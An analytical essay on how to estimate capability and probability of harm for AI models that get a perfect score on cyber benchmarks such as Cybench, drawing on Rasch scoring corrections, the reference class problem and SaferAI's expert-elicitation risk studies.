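Schools and licensing bodies have to give perfect scorers a number, so psychometricians have developed many ways of producing one. Software for the Rasch model starts by leaving these people out. *Extreme scores*, a manual page for the Rasch program Winsteps, explains that the program drops perfect and zero scorers, along with any question that everyone got right or wrong, while it estimates everything else. These removals can create new perfect scorers, and the program then drops those too. If each person solves every question up to some difficulty and none beyond it, this process removes all the data.

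The program then pretends that perfect scorers missed a small part of a question. Winsteps' *EXTRSC= extreme score correction for extreme measures* sets this adjustment at 0.3 points by default and says that no size is correct. It mentions that the statistician Joseph Berkson recommended 0.5, while work by John Tukey suggests 0.167. A smaller adjustment gives a higher estimate. For 40 tasks of difficulty 0, the common methods give these results:

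| Method | Estimated θ |
|---|---|
| Capability at which a perfect score has a 50% chance | 4.0 |
| Subtract 0.5 of a task | 4.4 |
| Firth's correction | 4.4 |
| Subtract 0.3 of a task | 4.9 |
| Count 100% as 99.5% | 5.3 |
| Subtract 0.167 of a task | 5.5 |

Firth's correction removes the main bias of the best-fitting estimate and gives a finite answer even when that estimate is infinite. *A modified score function for monotone likelihood* (2026) notes that in a large family of statistical models, including this one, the correction is equivalent to using the Jeffreys prior, although it appears to use no prior. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) applies the 99.5% rule to AI models. It ranks them on a capability scale built from 40 benchmark measures, and caps accuracies at 99.5% before converting them to logits.

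These estimates range over about 1.4 logits, and the data give no reason to prefer one over another. They all assume that nobody would have given the person this test unless it seemed suitable, so a perfect scorer is probably only a little above its range. Wright (1998) states this assumption openly in *Estimating Rasch Measures for Extreme Scores*. Wright's rule of thumb is to place perfect scorers 1.0 to 1.2 logits above people who missed one question, and to go higher only with convincing justification. Under this rule, a model that solves all 40 tasks is at about 4.7 to 4.9 logits.

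The assumption is reasonable in a school, where teachers choose a test for a particular class, but it is much weaker for AI. Cybench dates from 2024, and developers kept running it on new models partly to compare them with old ones. Any of these corrections would assign the same capability to Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview and every stronger model. The corrections are fine for calculating an average or drawing a chart, but they aren't evidence about how far above the benchmark a model is.

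Bayesian estimates have the advantage of an explicit assumption, the prior, but even when people agree on the prior, the choice of summary can matter. Choi reanalysed 1,000 people's answers to five questions from the Law School Admission Test, which 298 of them answered perfectly. On Choi's scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means mastery of every task in the field, the posterior for these 298 people has an average of 0.67 and a peak of 0.75, and the best-fitting value is 1.00. A report could therefore describe the same five correct answers as 67%, 75% or 100% of mastery. Choi recommends always giving the uncertainty next to the estimate and never reporting the best-fitting value as a person's level.

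Some researchers assign every AI model with a perfect score the average capability of a comparison group. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) uses the average for models from the previous half-year as its baseline, which is the best available estimate when a new model has solved every task and only its score is known. This estimate is based purely on a prior, and it will usually be too low if models are improving.

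An analyst who enters the lower limit, θ = 2.55, into a risk model is making a cautious claim about capability, but if harm rises with capability, the result is the lowest harm estimate in the range. Winkler and colleagues describe a similar problem in medical testing. A newborn was the first to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Using the highest plausible false-positive rate, 3 in 13,000, the baby had a 1.8% chance of having the disorder. Updating a prior based on expert advice with the 13,000 results gave an average false-positive rate of 1 in 14,000, and the chance of the disorder was then 5.3%. The cautious assumption about the test had made the disorder look less likely than it was.

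## Three meanings of the probability of harm given a maximum score

Three analysts could each report "the probability of harm given a maximum score" and mean different things. One might enter the lower limit on capability into a risk model, which gives the harm probability for one of the weakest models that could plausibly have earned a perfect score. Another might average over every model that earns a perfect score, and a third might consider Mythos Preview alone. Their results could differ several-fold without anyone having made a mistake.

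The analysts first need to agree on a specific harm, such as a particular criminal group breaking into a particular company's network within a year. The harm curve, h(θ), is the probability of that event if the group has a model of capability θ and everything else stays the same, including the group's skills and the company's defences. Let c be the capability a model needs to get the benchmark's maximum score.

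The exactly-at-ceiling reading is the value of the harm curve at that point:

h(c)

It is the probability of harm from a model that can do the benchmark's hardest task but nothing harder. A developer might use it when deciding in advance what to do once a model gets a perfect score. The first model to do so will have capability close to c if capability improves in small steps, but could be far above c after a large jump.

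The at-least reading is the average of the harm curve over all models at or above the ceiling. If f(θ) describes how common each level of capability is in some population of models, the average is

E[h(θ) | θ ≥ c] = ∫ h(θ) f(θ) dθ ÷ ∫ f(θ) dθ,

where both integrals run from c upward. The population behind f is the reference population. This reading answers the question "How likely is the harm, on average, among models with a perfect score?" A regulator who wants a single rule for all such models needs an average of this kind, because the rule can't depend on anything except the score.

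The particular-model reading is the probability of harm from one named model:

P(harm | maximum score, E)

Here E is everything else the analyst knows about the model, such as its results on harder tests. A company needs this probability when it decides whether to release that model. If E is informative only about capability, the probability is the average of h(θ) over the analyst's posterior for θ. But some facts affect harm directly, such as whether the developer blocks hacking requests or lets anyone download the model and remove the safeguards. If E includes such facts, the analyst has to change the harm curve as well as the estimate of θ.

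The three readings give the same probability when the harm curve is flat above c, as in the earlier phishing example. The steeper the curve is above c, the more the probability depends on which reading is used.

### Two populations and one score

Suppose the models at or above the ceiling, all of which get a perfect score, come in three levels of capability. Models at the lowest level are just at the ceiling and have a 5% probability of harm. Models at the middle level have a 10% probability, and those at the highest level have a 30% probability.

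In population A, 80% of these models are at the lowest level, 15% at the middle level and 5% at the highest. The at-least probability is

0.80 × 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.07.

In population B, the shares are 20%, 40% and 40%:

0.20 × 0.05 + 0.40 × 0.10 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.17.

The at-least probability more than doubles, although the benchmark, the score and the harm curve are the same in both cases. The exactly-at-ceiling probability is 5% in both populations because it doesn't depend on how many stronger models there are. With other shares, the at-least probability could be anywhere between 5% and 30%, so its value depends on the choice of reference population.

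Suppose the testers also give one perfect scorer a harder test, which models at the three levels pass 5%, 50% and 95% of the time. Bayes' rule then gives a particular-model probability for each possible result.

| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Model exactly at the ceiling | 5% | 5% |
| Average model with a perfect score | 7% | 17% |
| This model, if it passes the harder test | 15% | 23% |
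| This model, if it fails the harder test | 6% | 9% |

The harder test makes the choice of population less important. Before the test, the estimate for population B is 2.4 times the estimate for population A. Afterwards, the ratio is about 1.6, whichever result the testers get. The choice still matters because one more test doesn't determine the model's level.

A Bayesian prior plays the same role as a reference population. The two analysts in the previous section put the chance that the model's capability is above 6 at 0.6% and 43%. If the probability of harm is 5% below that level and 30% above it, the first analyst's estimate is about 5% and the second's is about 16%. Both use the same harm curve, so their estimates differ only because they disagree about which models tend to get perfect scores.

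### Which models belong in the population

With real models, an analyst could defend several choices of population. It could include every model that has ever earned a perfect score, only those now available to the public, or those plus the ones that developers keep for internal use. Each model could count once, or in proportion to how much attackers use it. A forecaster might want to include models that don't exist yet.

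These choices can change the answer a lot. For illustration, this example places Opus 4.6 at the lowest of the three levels and Mythos Preview at the highest. In February 2026, when Opus 4.6 was the only perfect scorer, the at-least probability would have been 5%. In April, it would have been 17.5% with both models counted equally, or 7.5% if the analyst weighted them by use and attackers used Opus 4.6 nine times as often as Mythos Preview.

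The change from February to April illustrates a general problem. When models first reach the maximum score on a benchmark, most perfect scorers are probably near the ceiling. As developers train better models, more of the perfect scorers are far above it, and the at-least probability rises even if nobody changes the benchmark or learns anything new about harm. An at-least probability therefore needs a date as well as a population, and one calculated soon after saturation will usually become too low.

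Even if nothing is known about the shares, giving every level equal weight doesn't avoid the choice, because the result depends on how the analyst divides the levels, which is arbitrary. For the three levels above, equal weights give a probability of 15%. Dividing the highest level in two, both with a harm probability of 30%, raises the result to 19%. Dividing the lowest level instead lowers it to 12.5%.

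The philosopher of science Rudolf Carnap illustrated the same difficulty in *Statistical and Inductive Probability* (1955) with an urn of blue, red and yellow balls in unknown proportions. Someone who treats "blue" and "not blue" as equally likely gets a probability of one half for blue and one quarter for red. Starting with "red" and "not red" reverses the two numbers. Carnap's remedy was to assign equal probabilities only under one division of the possibilities, chosen in advance. This removes the contradiction, but somebody still has to choose the division, and for AI models no choice is obviously right.

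### The reference class problem

Philosophers call the general difficulty the reference class problem. Any individual case belongs to many classes, the frequency of an event differs between them, and it isn't obvious which frequency applies to that case.

The problem is clearest in the work of Hans Reichenbach, who defined probability through frequencies. According to Reichenbach, in *Philosophical Foundations of Probability*, a probability is a relation between two classes. One is the reference class A, such as throws of a die, and the other is the attribute class B, such as throws that land on six. The probability from A to B is the limit of a frequency:

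P(A, B) = limit of (number of cases in both A and B) ÷ (number of cases in A), as the cases in A accumulate.

A probability statement that leaves out the class A is incomplete, or "elliptic" in Reichenbach's word, and is acceptable only when the context makes the class obvious. "The probability of harm is 7%" is plainly incomplete. "The probability of harm given a maximum score is 7%" looks complete because it names a condition, but readers may still imagine different sets of models.

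Reichenbach also treated the existence of a probability between any two given classes as an empirical question. The frequency only has to settle within a number of cases that people can observe, which Reichenbach called a practical limit, so the series need not be infinite. Perfect scorers may not meet even this condition. If the first 100 had the mix in population A and the next 100 the mix in population B, the expected frequency of harm would be 7% after 100 scorers and 12% after 200, and still rising. On this view, an at-least probability without a date could lack a definite value.

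Reichenbach's account fits single cases least well because a frequency belongs to a class, so strictly speaking one throw of a die has no probability of its own. Reichenbach called the probability of an individual event "a fictitious property resulting from a transfer of meaning" from the class to the case. The transfer is still useful, because someone who acts on it repeatedly will do well in the long run. But for a decision about releasing one unusual model, there may be no long run of similar decisions.

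*A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* (Thorn, 2019) describes the standard advice for choosing a class, which goes back to Reichenbach and is to use the most specific class for which there is a well-supported and fairly precise frequency. A life insurer, for example, might use smokers of a certain age. For Mythos Preview, "models with a perfect Cybench score" is too broad, since testers have already found large differences among such models. "Models with a perfect Cybench score that can also reliably exploit Firefox" is closer, but that class has few members and no record of harms from which to calculate a frequency.

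Specific classes can also overlap. Suppose good data showed that 10% of perfect scorers and 2% of models whose developers monitor every user caused harm. A monitored model with a perfect score belongs to both classes, and neither class is more specific than the other. The two frequencies alone don't determine the probability of harm for models in both classes. Thorn proposes a formal way to handle such conflicts, but it requires accurate frequencies for the two classes, which nobody has for AI models.

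*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can greatly reduce the problem for someone who makes many individual predictions at the same time, though they can't solve it for a single case. A bank that scores a million loan applications can check its predictions across many groups of borrowers. Only a few models have perfect Cybench scores, so AI risk analysts are much closer to the single case.

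This scarcity is a good reason to use a harm curve. Analysts can't count how often perfect scorers lead to break-ins, but they can estimate how capable a model is and, separately, how harm depends on capability. The reference population then affects only the first estimate, and analysts can gradually replace it with evidence about the model.

### Total evidence and the particular model

Carnap thought that science needs two kinds of probability. His statistical probability is a frequency, which is a fact about the world, like the elasticity of a material. His inductive probability measures how strongly a body of evidence supports a hypothesis, so it can differ between people who have different evidence.

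Carnap's example has three people betting on the same die. One knows only that it is a cube. Another knows that someone has loaded it to favour one face, but not which face. Both should give the ace (the face with one dot) a probability of one in six. The third knows that the loading favours the ace and should give it a higher probability. The die is the same for all three, so these probabilities depend on what each person knows and can't be properties of the die.

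The harm curve fits Carnap's statistical concept of probability, since h(θ) is meant to describe how often attacks would succeed with a model of a given capability. The particular-model reading is an inductive probability, which depends on the evidence an analyst has. One analyst might know only that Mythos Preview has a perfect score, while another has also seen its 181 successes in the Firefox test. They should give different probabilities of harm, and both can be reasonable. The second analyst's probability is a better guide to a decision because it uses more evidence.

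According to Carnap, someone who gives an inductive probability without naming the evidence is by default referring to all the relevant information available to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* traces the corresponding rule, the requirement of total evidence, to his work of 1950 and notes that he regarded it as a rule of method. An analyst can use logic to work out how probable harm is given the Cybench score alone, and how probable it is given both the score and the Firefox result. Under the requirement, the analyst should act on the probability that takes both into account.

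*Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence* (Suppes, 1966) illustrates what happens when people ignore part of their evidence. In its example, each of two arguments leads to an estimate of the chance that a man named Jones will live at least another fifteen years, using only part of what is known about his age. Together, their premises show that he is between 55 and 60, so neither estimate is legitimate for someone who knows both premises. Similarly, a perfect score on one benchmark sets a lower limit on a model's capability, and a poor score on a harder benchmark of the same skill sets an upper limit. An analyst who has both results should use both to estimate the probability of harm.

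Suppes also doubted that anyone can fully meet the requirement. We may know so much about a personal acquaintance that we can't list all the evidence about his chance of survival. The objection applies to some extent to AI models too, since testers form many impressions of a model that never enter a system card. But analysts can still list the main results they used and mention any they left out. Decision theory gives them a reason to include as much as they can, because looking at free evidence before choosing never lowers the expected value of the choice for someone who updates by Bayes' rule. Evidence that takes months to collect isn't free in this sense, because waiting has drawbacks.

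An estimate based only on the Cybench score is therefore fine as an at-least probability for a rule that covers many models. But it is misleading if someone who has better evidence about Mythos Preview presents it as the risk from that model.

### The argument that the elicited number is a lower limit

An analyst may have only an elicited probability and a model with a perfect score. A simple argument seems to make the number useful without any reference population:

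1. A perfect score shows that the model's capability is at least c.
2. Harm does not fall as capability rises.
3. The experts estimated the probability of harm for a model exactly at c.
4. Therefore the experts' number is a lower limit on the probability of harm from the model.

In symbols, the first premise gives θ ≥ c, and the second then gives h(θ) ≥ h(c). If the experts' number, q, equals h(c), then h(θ) ≥ q. Every average of h(θ) over models at or above c is also at least q, so this lower limit holds for both populations in the earlier example and for any other, but the argument gives no upper limit.

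Any error in the experts' estimate of h(c) also carries over to the conclusion. If they estimate 5% and the true value is 1%, then 5% isn't a lower limit on the real risk. The argument does show that an expert who accepts the premises and gives 5% for a model at the ceiling should give at least 5% for any model with a perfect score.

### Memorised answers and the first premise

A model that has memorised solutions can get a perfect score with a capability below c. The analyst can allow for this possibility. Suppose the chance of harm is 2% without any AI model and 5% with a model at the ceiling, and the analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that memorisation explains the score. If a model with memorised answers at worst gives attackers no help, the lower limit becomes

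0.80 × 5% + 0.20 × 2% = 4.4%.

So a moderate suspicion of memorisation lowers the limit but leaves it above the 2% that applies without AI. If memorisation were almost certain, the limit would fall to that 2%, and the score would add nothing to it.

If the testers have no fresh tasks to rule out memorisation, the analyst can use a lower point on the harm curve. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study in which experts gave separate estimates for five Cybench tasks, whose first solve times ranged from 7 minutes to 5 hours and 30 minutes. If the solution to the hardest task were in a model's training data, an analyst could use the experts' estimate for the next hardest, which took the fastest team just over 4 hours. The resulting limit would be lower but easier to defend.

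A model can honestly pass every task while being slightly below c, as the gradual rise of the likelihood curve showed. Mythos Preview's ten successes in ten attempts at a single task give a 95% lower limit of only 74% for its success rate on that task. If c means solving the hardest task nearly every time, those ten runs don't quite establish that the model has reached it. Anthropic left out five tasks, so c also has to refer to the hardest task the model attempted, which may not be the hardest in Cybench.

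### Defenders who use the same models

The second premise can fail when defenders also have the stronger model. A group of attackers can do everything with a stronger model that it could do with a weaker one, and more, but companies can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses in their own software. Suppose an attack succeeds 50% of the time with a model at the ceiling, and would succeed 80% of the time with a stronger model if defences stayed the same. If defenders also use the stronger model to stop half of those successful attacks, the success rate falls to 40%. Harm is then less likely with the stronger model, and an estimate of 50% would be too high to serve as a lower limit.

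One reply is that h(θ) holds defences fixed by definition, so better defences can't lower it. This is correct, but the argument then gives a lower limit on harm in a world where defenders haven't responded, and an analyst who wants the probability of harm in the real world has to estimate their response separately. It is also unclear which defences the experts had in mind. Pilot participants asked Murray and colleagues what level of defence to assume, and experts answered with slightly different assumptions.

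A more practical reply is that defenders often benefit later than attackers. An attacker can use a new vulnerability immediately, but a company has to test and install the fix. The lower limit is therefore most plausible in the months after a model's release and for organisations that update slowly, such as small companies without security staff. It is least plausible when defenders get the model well before attackers do.

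The second premise is also stronger than the argument requires. The probability of harm can fall as capability rises, as long as it never drops below h(c). In the three-level example, better defences could lower the probability of harm at the highest level from 30% to 6%, and 5% would still be a lower limit.

A different problem arises when an analyst applies the argument to each step of an attack separately. In a risk model, the probability of each later step is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, and a stronger AI model changes which attacks get that far. Suppose a model at the ceiling gets attackers into 10% of companies, all of them poorly defended, and half of those attacks then succeed, for an overall success rate of 5%. A stronger model gets attackers into 30% of companies, including some with good defences, and 30% of those attacks succeed. The overall rate rises to 9%, even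 though the second step's success rate falls.

The pilot's experts estimated the chance of creating malware assuming that the group's phishing had already worked, so their estimate may not be a lower limit even if the risk of the whole attack never falls as models improve. The argument for a lower limit is safer for the probability that the whole attack succeeds, and probably safest for expected damage. Attackers with a better model may choose harder and more valuable targets, which could reduce their success rate while increasing the damage.

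### Experts who already imagined a stronger model

The design of these studies supports the third premise well. The experts in the pilot assumed that the given task was the hardest one the model could solve, and the later risk models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* likewise convert a Cybench score into the hardest task the model can solve. Under that setup, the experts' estimates are points on the harm curve.

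However, that instruction is hard to follow. No model's ability is limited to one task, and an expert who hears that a model can solve a very hard problem may picture a generally powerful system. Some of the written explanations in the pilot suggest this. One expert wrote that a model able to solve a task that involves escaping from a restricted Python environment "could probably be broadly helpful for attackers", including for evading defences. Another expected the abilities needed for the hardest task to generalise to other kinds of reasoning.

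These comments don't prove that the experts broke the rule. An expert who thinks the model can also do other tasks of similar difficulty is still estimating h(c), because nobody can judge how useful a model is to criminals without some view of its other abilities. An expert would break the rule by assuming that the model can also do harder tasks. The explanations are too short to tell which assumption the experts made, and some may have made both.

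The order of the questions may have raised the top estimates too. The experts saw the tasks in order of increasing difficulty, and some told Murray and colleagues that they felt inclined to raise their estimate each time. An estimate that is too high for this reason isn't a lower limit either, even if the expert imagined the right model.

The hardest task in the pilot isn't the hardest in Cybench, where four others have longer first solve times, and this may have pushed the estimates down. Murray and colleagues nevertheless present the top estimates as applying to models that saturate the benchmark. If the experts took the question literally, they described a model that scores somewhat below the maximum, and their answer is a more cautious lower limit than the argument requires. It is hard to know whether this outweighs the factors that push the estimates up.

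Suppose an expert imagines the typical model that can do the hardest task and answers 7%, the at-least probability for population A. That number is too high to be a lower limit for all perfect scorers, because models just at the ceiling have a probability of only 5%. It is still too low for models at the middle and highest levels. Whether 7% is a valid lower limit for a particular model depends on how far above the ceiling that model is.

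The mistake gets worse if an analyst then corrects the number for censoring, which means raising an estimate for a model exactly at the ceiling to allow for stronger models. In population B, the at-least probability is 17%, or 3.4 times the 5% at the ceiling. An analyst who mistakes the expert's 7% for h(c) and multiplies it by 3.4 gets 24%, well above the correct 17%. This counts the stronger models twice, because the expert already had them in mind when giving the 7%.

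If the expert had already imagined population B and answered 17%, the same correction would give 58%, which can't be right because even models at the highest level have only a 30% probability of harm. A corrected average above every plausible value of the harm curve is a clear sign of double counting, but smaller errors, such as 24% instead of 17%, would pass this check.

The best remedy is to ask the experts about two models. One can do the hardest task but fails a specified harder one, which makes the limit on its ability concrete. The other can do the hardest task and may be able to do much more. If an expert gives the same answer for both, either they think harm levels off above the ceiling or they didn't take the limit into account, and a short follow-up can establish which. If the experts are no longer available, the analyst can present the result under both interpretations. For an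 answer of 7% and population B, the result is 7% if the expert had already allowed for stronger models and 24% if they hadn't.

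## What experts have been asked about models that saturate a benchmark

An expert's estimate of the probability of harm from a model at the top of a benchmark needs raising if the expert pictured a model just capable of the top score, but not if they already allowed for stronger ones. Which of these they pictured depends largely on how the researchers worded the question. SaferAI has run two studies that tie harm to benchmark scores, a pilot workshop published in March 2025 and the nine cyber risk models of December 2025. The wording in these studies is less consistent than it first appears. Other researchers have asked how likely a harm would be if AI gave people a certain real-world ability, whatever its benchmark scores.

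### The malware workshop

In their pilot, Murray and colleagues asked experts about one step of an attack in which a criminal group sends targeted phishing emails to an S&P 500 company, gets into its systems, installs malware, and steals data or money. The experts estimated the probability that the group would successfully create and deploy the malware, assuming that the phishing had worked and that the group could use the AI model however it liked. The organisers told them that the probability without AI was 25%, a figure from professional forecasters in a separate study.

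The experts then went through the five Cybench tasks, treating each in turn as the hardest one the AI model could solve. They had 15 minutes per task: half to read a description and write down a first estimate, five minutes to discuss it, and the rest to revise it. Two groups, A and B, held separate discussions.

The organisers invited 20 specialists. Eleven accepted, but two of them couldn't attend and two more left after the first hour, so seven people answered every question. Murray and colleagues then excluded two of the seven because they had misinterpreted the question, so its exact wording is worth examining closely.

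The table shows the average revised estimates of the five remaining experts.

| Hardest task the AI model can solve | First solve time | Group A (three experts) | Group B (two experts) | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 min | 28% | 25.5% | 27% |
| Network Tools | 42 min | 42% | 27.5% | 36% |
| Unbreakable | 2 h 3 min | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 4 h 4 min | 58% | 33% | 48% |
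| Frog WAF | 5 h 30 min | 72% | 38% | 58% |

Murray and colleagues report that access to a model that saturates Cybench would raise the probability of success from 25% to 40–65%. None of the five experts gave a final answer in that range for the hardest task. The three experts in Group A answered 70%, 70% and 75%, and both in Group B answered 38%. The published range is a statistical compromise between two opinions and doesn't show what a typical expert believed.

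"Saturates" is also too strong a word for the model in the question. The hardest task it solves is Frog WAF, in which the attacker has to get commands past a web application firewall, a filter that blocks suspicious input to a website. The organisers left out four Cybench tasks with longer first solve times because they had less to do with malware. A model that solves nothing harder than Frog WAF would therefore solve at most 36 of the 40 tasks, or 90%.

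The average estimate was still rising by ten points from one task to the next at the end of the table, so the missing tasks matter more than they would if the estimates had levelled off. The experts' answers are no reason to think that a model with a perfect score, let alone one much more capable than that score requires, would be only as dangerous as the model they considered.

### Why the two groups disagreed

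Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that can solve hard technical problems would help them a lot. It also thought the harder tasks came close to real malware development. Group B saw the tasks as isolated puzzles, whereas real malware development involves many connected problems at once. It added that few criminals know how to use a language model well.

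Discussion made people's views more alike within each group. For Just Another Pickle Jail, one member of Group A first wrote 40%, then moved to 55% after talking to colleagues who had written 55% and 60%. A member of Group B noted after a discussion that it was better to ask whether a task resembled a real network than whether it was hard. The averages might have been different if people had been assigned to different groups, so the five estimates are closer to two independent opinions than to five.

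Murray and colleagues suggest treating Group B's estimates as a conservative lower bound. The estimates are reasonable as a description of the more cautious view among the experts, but they aren't a lower limit in the logical sense used in the previous section, because Group B could also have overestimated how much AI helps.

Both groups considered the same hypothetical AI model, so they disagreed about the harm curve, not about capability. More benchmark results would do little to settle this. Murray and colleagues argue that building more capture-the-flag tasks won't help, and that researchers should measure directly how much AI improves an attacker's performance. The disagreement also affects how much censoring matters. Group A's average rose by 13 points between the last two tasks and Group B's by only five, so a model above the ceiling is a bigger worry for someone who agrees with Group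 A.

Two experts in Group A seem to have judged how useful the Unbreakable task is, instead of how useful a model would be if it could do that task and every easier one. They lowered their estimates when they reached Unbreakable, even though its first solve time is about three times that of Network Tools. One of them explained that the task seemed more tedious than creative and that the previous model could be more useful to the attackers. But if the tasks are in order of difficulty, a model that can solve Unbreakable can also solve Network Tools, so it should be at least as useful. This mistake lowers estimates, while imagining too powerful a model raises them, and a single answer could contain both mistakes.

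Participants also wanted to know whether the model could solve the task consistently or only once in several attempts. A model that succeeds once in 20 attempts may be good enough for an attacker who can retry in private, but not for one whose first failure sets off an alarm.

### The "saturated" setting in the nine risk models

In the nine-scenario study, Murray and colleagues compared the risk without AI to the risk with AI in two settings. "State of the art" represents the best AI of autumn 2025, and "saturated" represents AI that has reached the top of two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. In each setting, one task from each benchmark represents the hardest tasks that the AI can do.

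For the state of the art, the experts considered Labyrinth Linguist, 19th in difficulty on Cybench, and a file-writing flaw in the Paddle software library, 14th on BountyBench. For the saturated setting, they considered Randsubware and a flaw in PyTorch Lightning. The PyTorch Lightning flaw is the hardest of the 47 BountyBench tasks in the researchers' ranking, but Randsubware is only 38th of 42 on Cybench. (Cybench's code repository contains two more tasks than the 40 in the original paper.) Murray and colleagues describe the saturated setting as AI that can reliably perform all the tasks, but on Cybench, as in the pilot, four tasks were harder than the one the experts considered.

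The analysts also had to turn the results of real AI systems into a single "hardest task", and real results are untidy. The best system on BountyBench at the time, an OpenAI coding agent, had solved five tasks, which stood at positions 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 in the ranking. Its hardest solved task was therefore the 41st, but it had failed most of the easier ones. Murray and colleagues added up the five positions, which gives 113, and looked for the longest run of tasks from the bottom of the ranking with a sum no greater than that:

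1 + 2 + … + 14 = 105 ≤ 113 < 120 = 1 + 2 + … + 15.

They therefore treated the agent as a system that can do only the 14 easiest tasks. This is a sensible compromise, but an expert would then be imagining a system quite unlike the real agent, which could sometimes do much harder tasks.

For Cybench, they multiplied the share of tasks solved by the length of the list. A score of about 90% therefore reaches Randsubware, since 38 of 42 is 90.5%. Censoring in this risk model begins about ten points below the maximum score, so Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a corrected score of 96%, would get the same risk estimate as Claude Mythos Preview, with 100%.

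To be cautious, Murray and colleagues counted a task as failed if the testers hadn't run it. Anthropic ran 35 of the 42 tasks, and Mythos Preview solved all 35. Following the rule mechanically would give the model a score of 83% and place it at the 35th task, below the saturated setting. A careful analyst would move it up to the saturated setting, which is the highest available.

### Human experts, simulated experts and growing uncertainty

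Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts and recruited nine to work on the scenario of ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other scenarios, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the estimates while playing five invented specialists, such as a malware reverse engineer and a threat intelligence analyst. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

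For the ransomware scenario, which has estimates from both human and simulated experts, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and at most 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by as much as 70%. Because the risk model multiplies all of these together, the human experts' estimates implied a far larger increase in total risk, in places more than ten times as large. The estimates for the other eight scenarios may therefore be too low for reasons unrelated to the benchmark's ceiling.

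In seven of the nine scenarios, estimated total risk was higher with state-of-the-art AI than without AI, and phishing by amateurs rose most in relative terms. In the other two, ransomware against large companies and espionage by states, it was lower with AI. The simulated experts argued that current AI tools would slow or mislead skilled attackers. Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. The simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which cut off the high values that had been raising the average. The decreases are therefore weak evidence that such AI reduces risk. At saturation, total risk was again well above the state-of-the-art level.

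As the tasks got harder, the human experts disagreed more about quantities, while their disagreement about probabilities stayed roughly constant. Probabilities can't exceed 100%, which limits how far apart two experts can be, but estimates of the number of attacks or the damage from each have no such limit. At the higher capability levels, the human experts' average for total risk was above the 75th percentile of the distribution, so a minority of very high values accounted for much of the expected damage.

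The simulated experts' uncertainty had no clear pattern and was lowest for state-of-the-art AI. The uncertainty ranges at saturation are therefore probably too narrow for most scenarios, even for a model exactly at the benchmark's ceiling.

The human experts' discussions also suggest which factors could keep rising above the ceiling. Some experts put the chance of successfully encrypting a company's data close to 100% at the highest levels, so a stronger model could hardly increase it. Some thought the number of ransomware groups depends mainly on nontechnical obstacles. For example, LockBit, a gang that rented out its ransomware, had asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Several also expected ransom payments to depend on what the victim can afford. The number of attempts per group seemed to have more room to grow, because AI could most speed up the slowest parts of the work, finding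 vulnerabilities and writing exploits. However, some experts thought groups would limit their attempts to avoid attracting attention.

### "The hardest task" and "all tasks up to"

The companion paper on method, by Murray and colleagues, describes in two ways the AI model that experts should imagine. In the main text, a task is the hardest a model can perform if the model solves it more than nine times out of ten, also solves easier tasks, and mostly fails or makes mistakes on harder ones. This definition answers the pilot participants' question about consistency and sets both an upper and a lower limit on the model's ability. An estimate for the top of the benchmark therefore applies to a model whose ability is exactly at the benchmark's ceiling.

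The wording is different in a chart in the same paper, where the experts consider an AI model that "could perform all tasks up to task X". The phrase allows success on harder tasks, so a model that can do tasks 1 to 20 fits the description for X = 10, as does every stronger model. Taken literally, this is the at-least reading, and it specifies no reference population to average over.

| Where the wording appears | What the expert assumes about the AI model | Reading it fits best |
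|---|---|---|
| Murray and colleagues, pilot question | This task is the hardest it can solve | Exactly at the ceiling |
| Murray and colleagues, definition in the text | It solves this task over 90% of the time and mostly fails harder ones | Exactly at the ceiling |
| Murray and colleagues, prompt for simulated experts | This task is its limit, and it makes errors or fails on anything harder | Exactly at the ceiling |
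| Murray and colleagues, wording on the chart | It can do all tasks up to this one | At least |
| Murray and colleagues, summary of "saturated" | It can reliably do every task in the benchmarks | At least |

The pilot question and the instructions to the simulated experts use the stricter wording, so it is the better guide to what the numbers mean. The authors use the looser wording when they summarise the results. Someone who reads only the summary will probably think the estimates for a saturated benchmark cover every model with a top score, but most of the evidence suggests they describe a model just good enough to get one.

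The difference doesn't matter for some claims. As an example of what their method could produce, Murray and colleagues imagine being 90% confident that annual damage will exceed $1 billion if a model scores above a certain level. An estimate for a model exactly at that level can support this claim, by the lower-limit argument in the previous section. But a company deciding whether a model is safe to release needs a claim that damage will stay below some amount, which the estimate can't support.

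The strict definition also works least well at the top of the benchmark, where it matters most. For a model in the middle, an expert can look up the harder tasks that the model is supposed to fail. BountyBench has no tasks harder than its last one, so each expert has to invent an upper limit on the ability of a model that solves it. The organisers also encourage the experts to infer what broader abilities such a model would have. That is good advice, since real attacks differ from benchmark tasks, but without a concrete limit one expert may infer much more than another.

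### One top setting for every stronger model

SaferAI's risk models are Bayesian networks, in which each quantity has a probability distribution that depends on the quantities linked to it. The benchmark score is the first quantity in the network and can take only a fixed set of values, one for each task the experts considered. Once an AI model reaches the highest value, further evidence of its ability can't raise the estimate, so Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview get the same estimate.

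An analyst who is unsure about a model's capability can spread the probability over several values. In the middle of the scale this works well, because the model could be better or worse than its score suggests. At the top, the analyst can only move probability downwards. To illustrate with the pilot's averages, suppose an analyst gives an 80% chance that a model belongs at the top task and a 20% chance that it belongs one task lower. The estimate becomes

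0.80 × 58% + 0.20 × 48% = 56%.

The network has no value for "stronger than anything we asked about", so when an analyst admits uncertainty about a very strong model, the model can only look slightly safer, never more dangerous.

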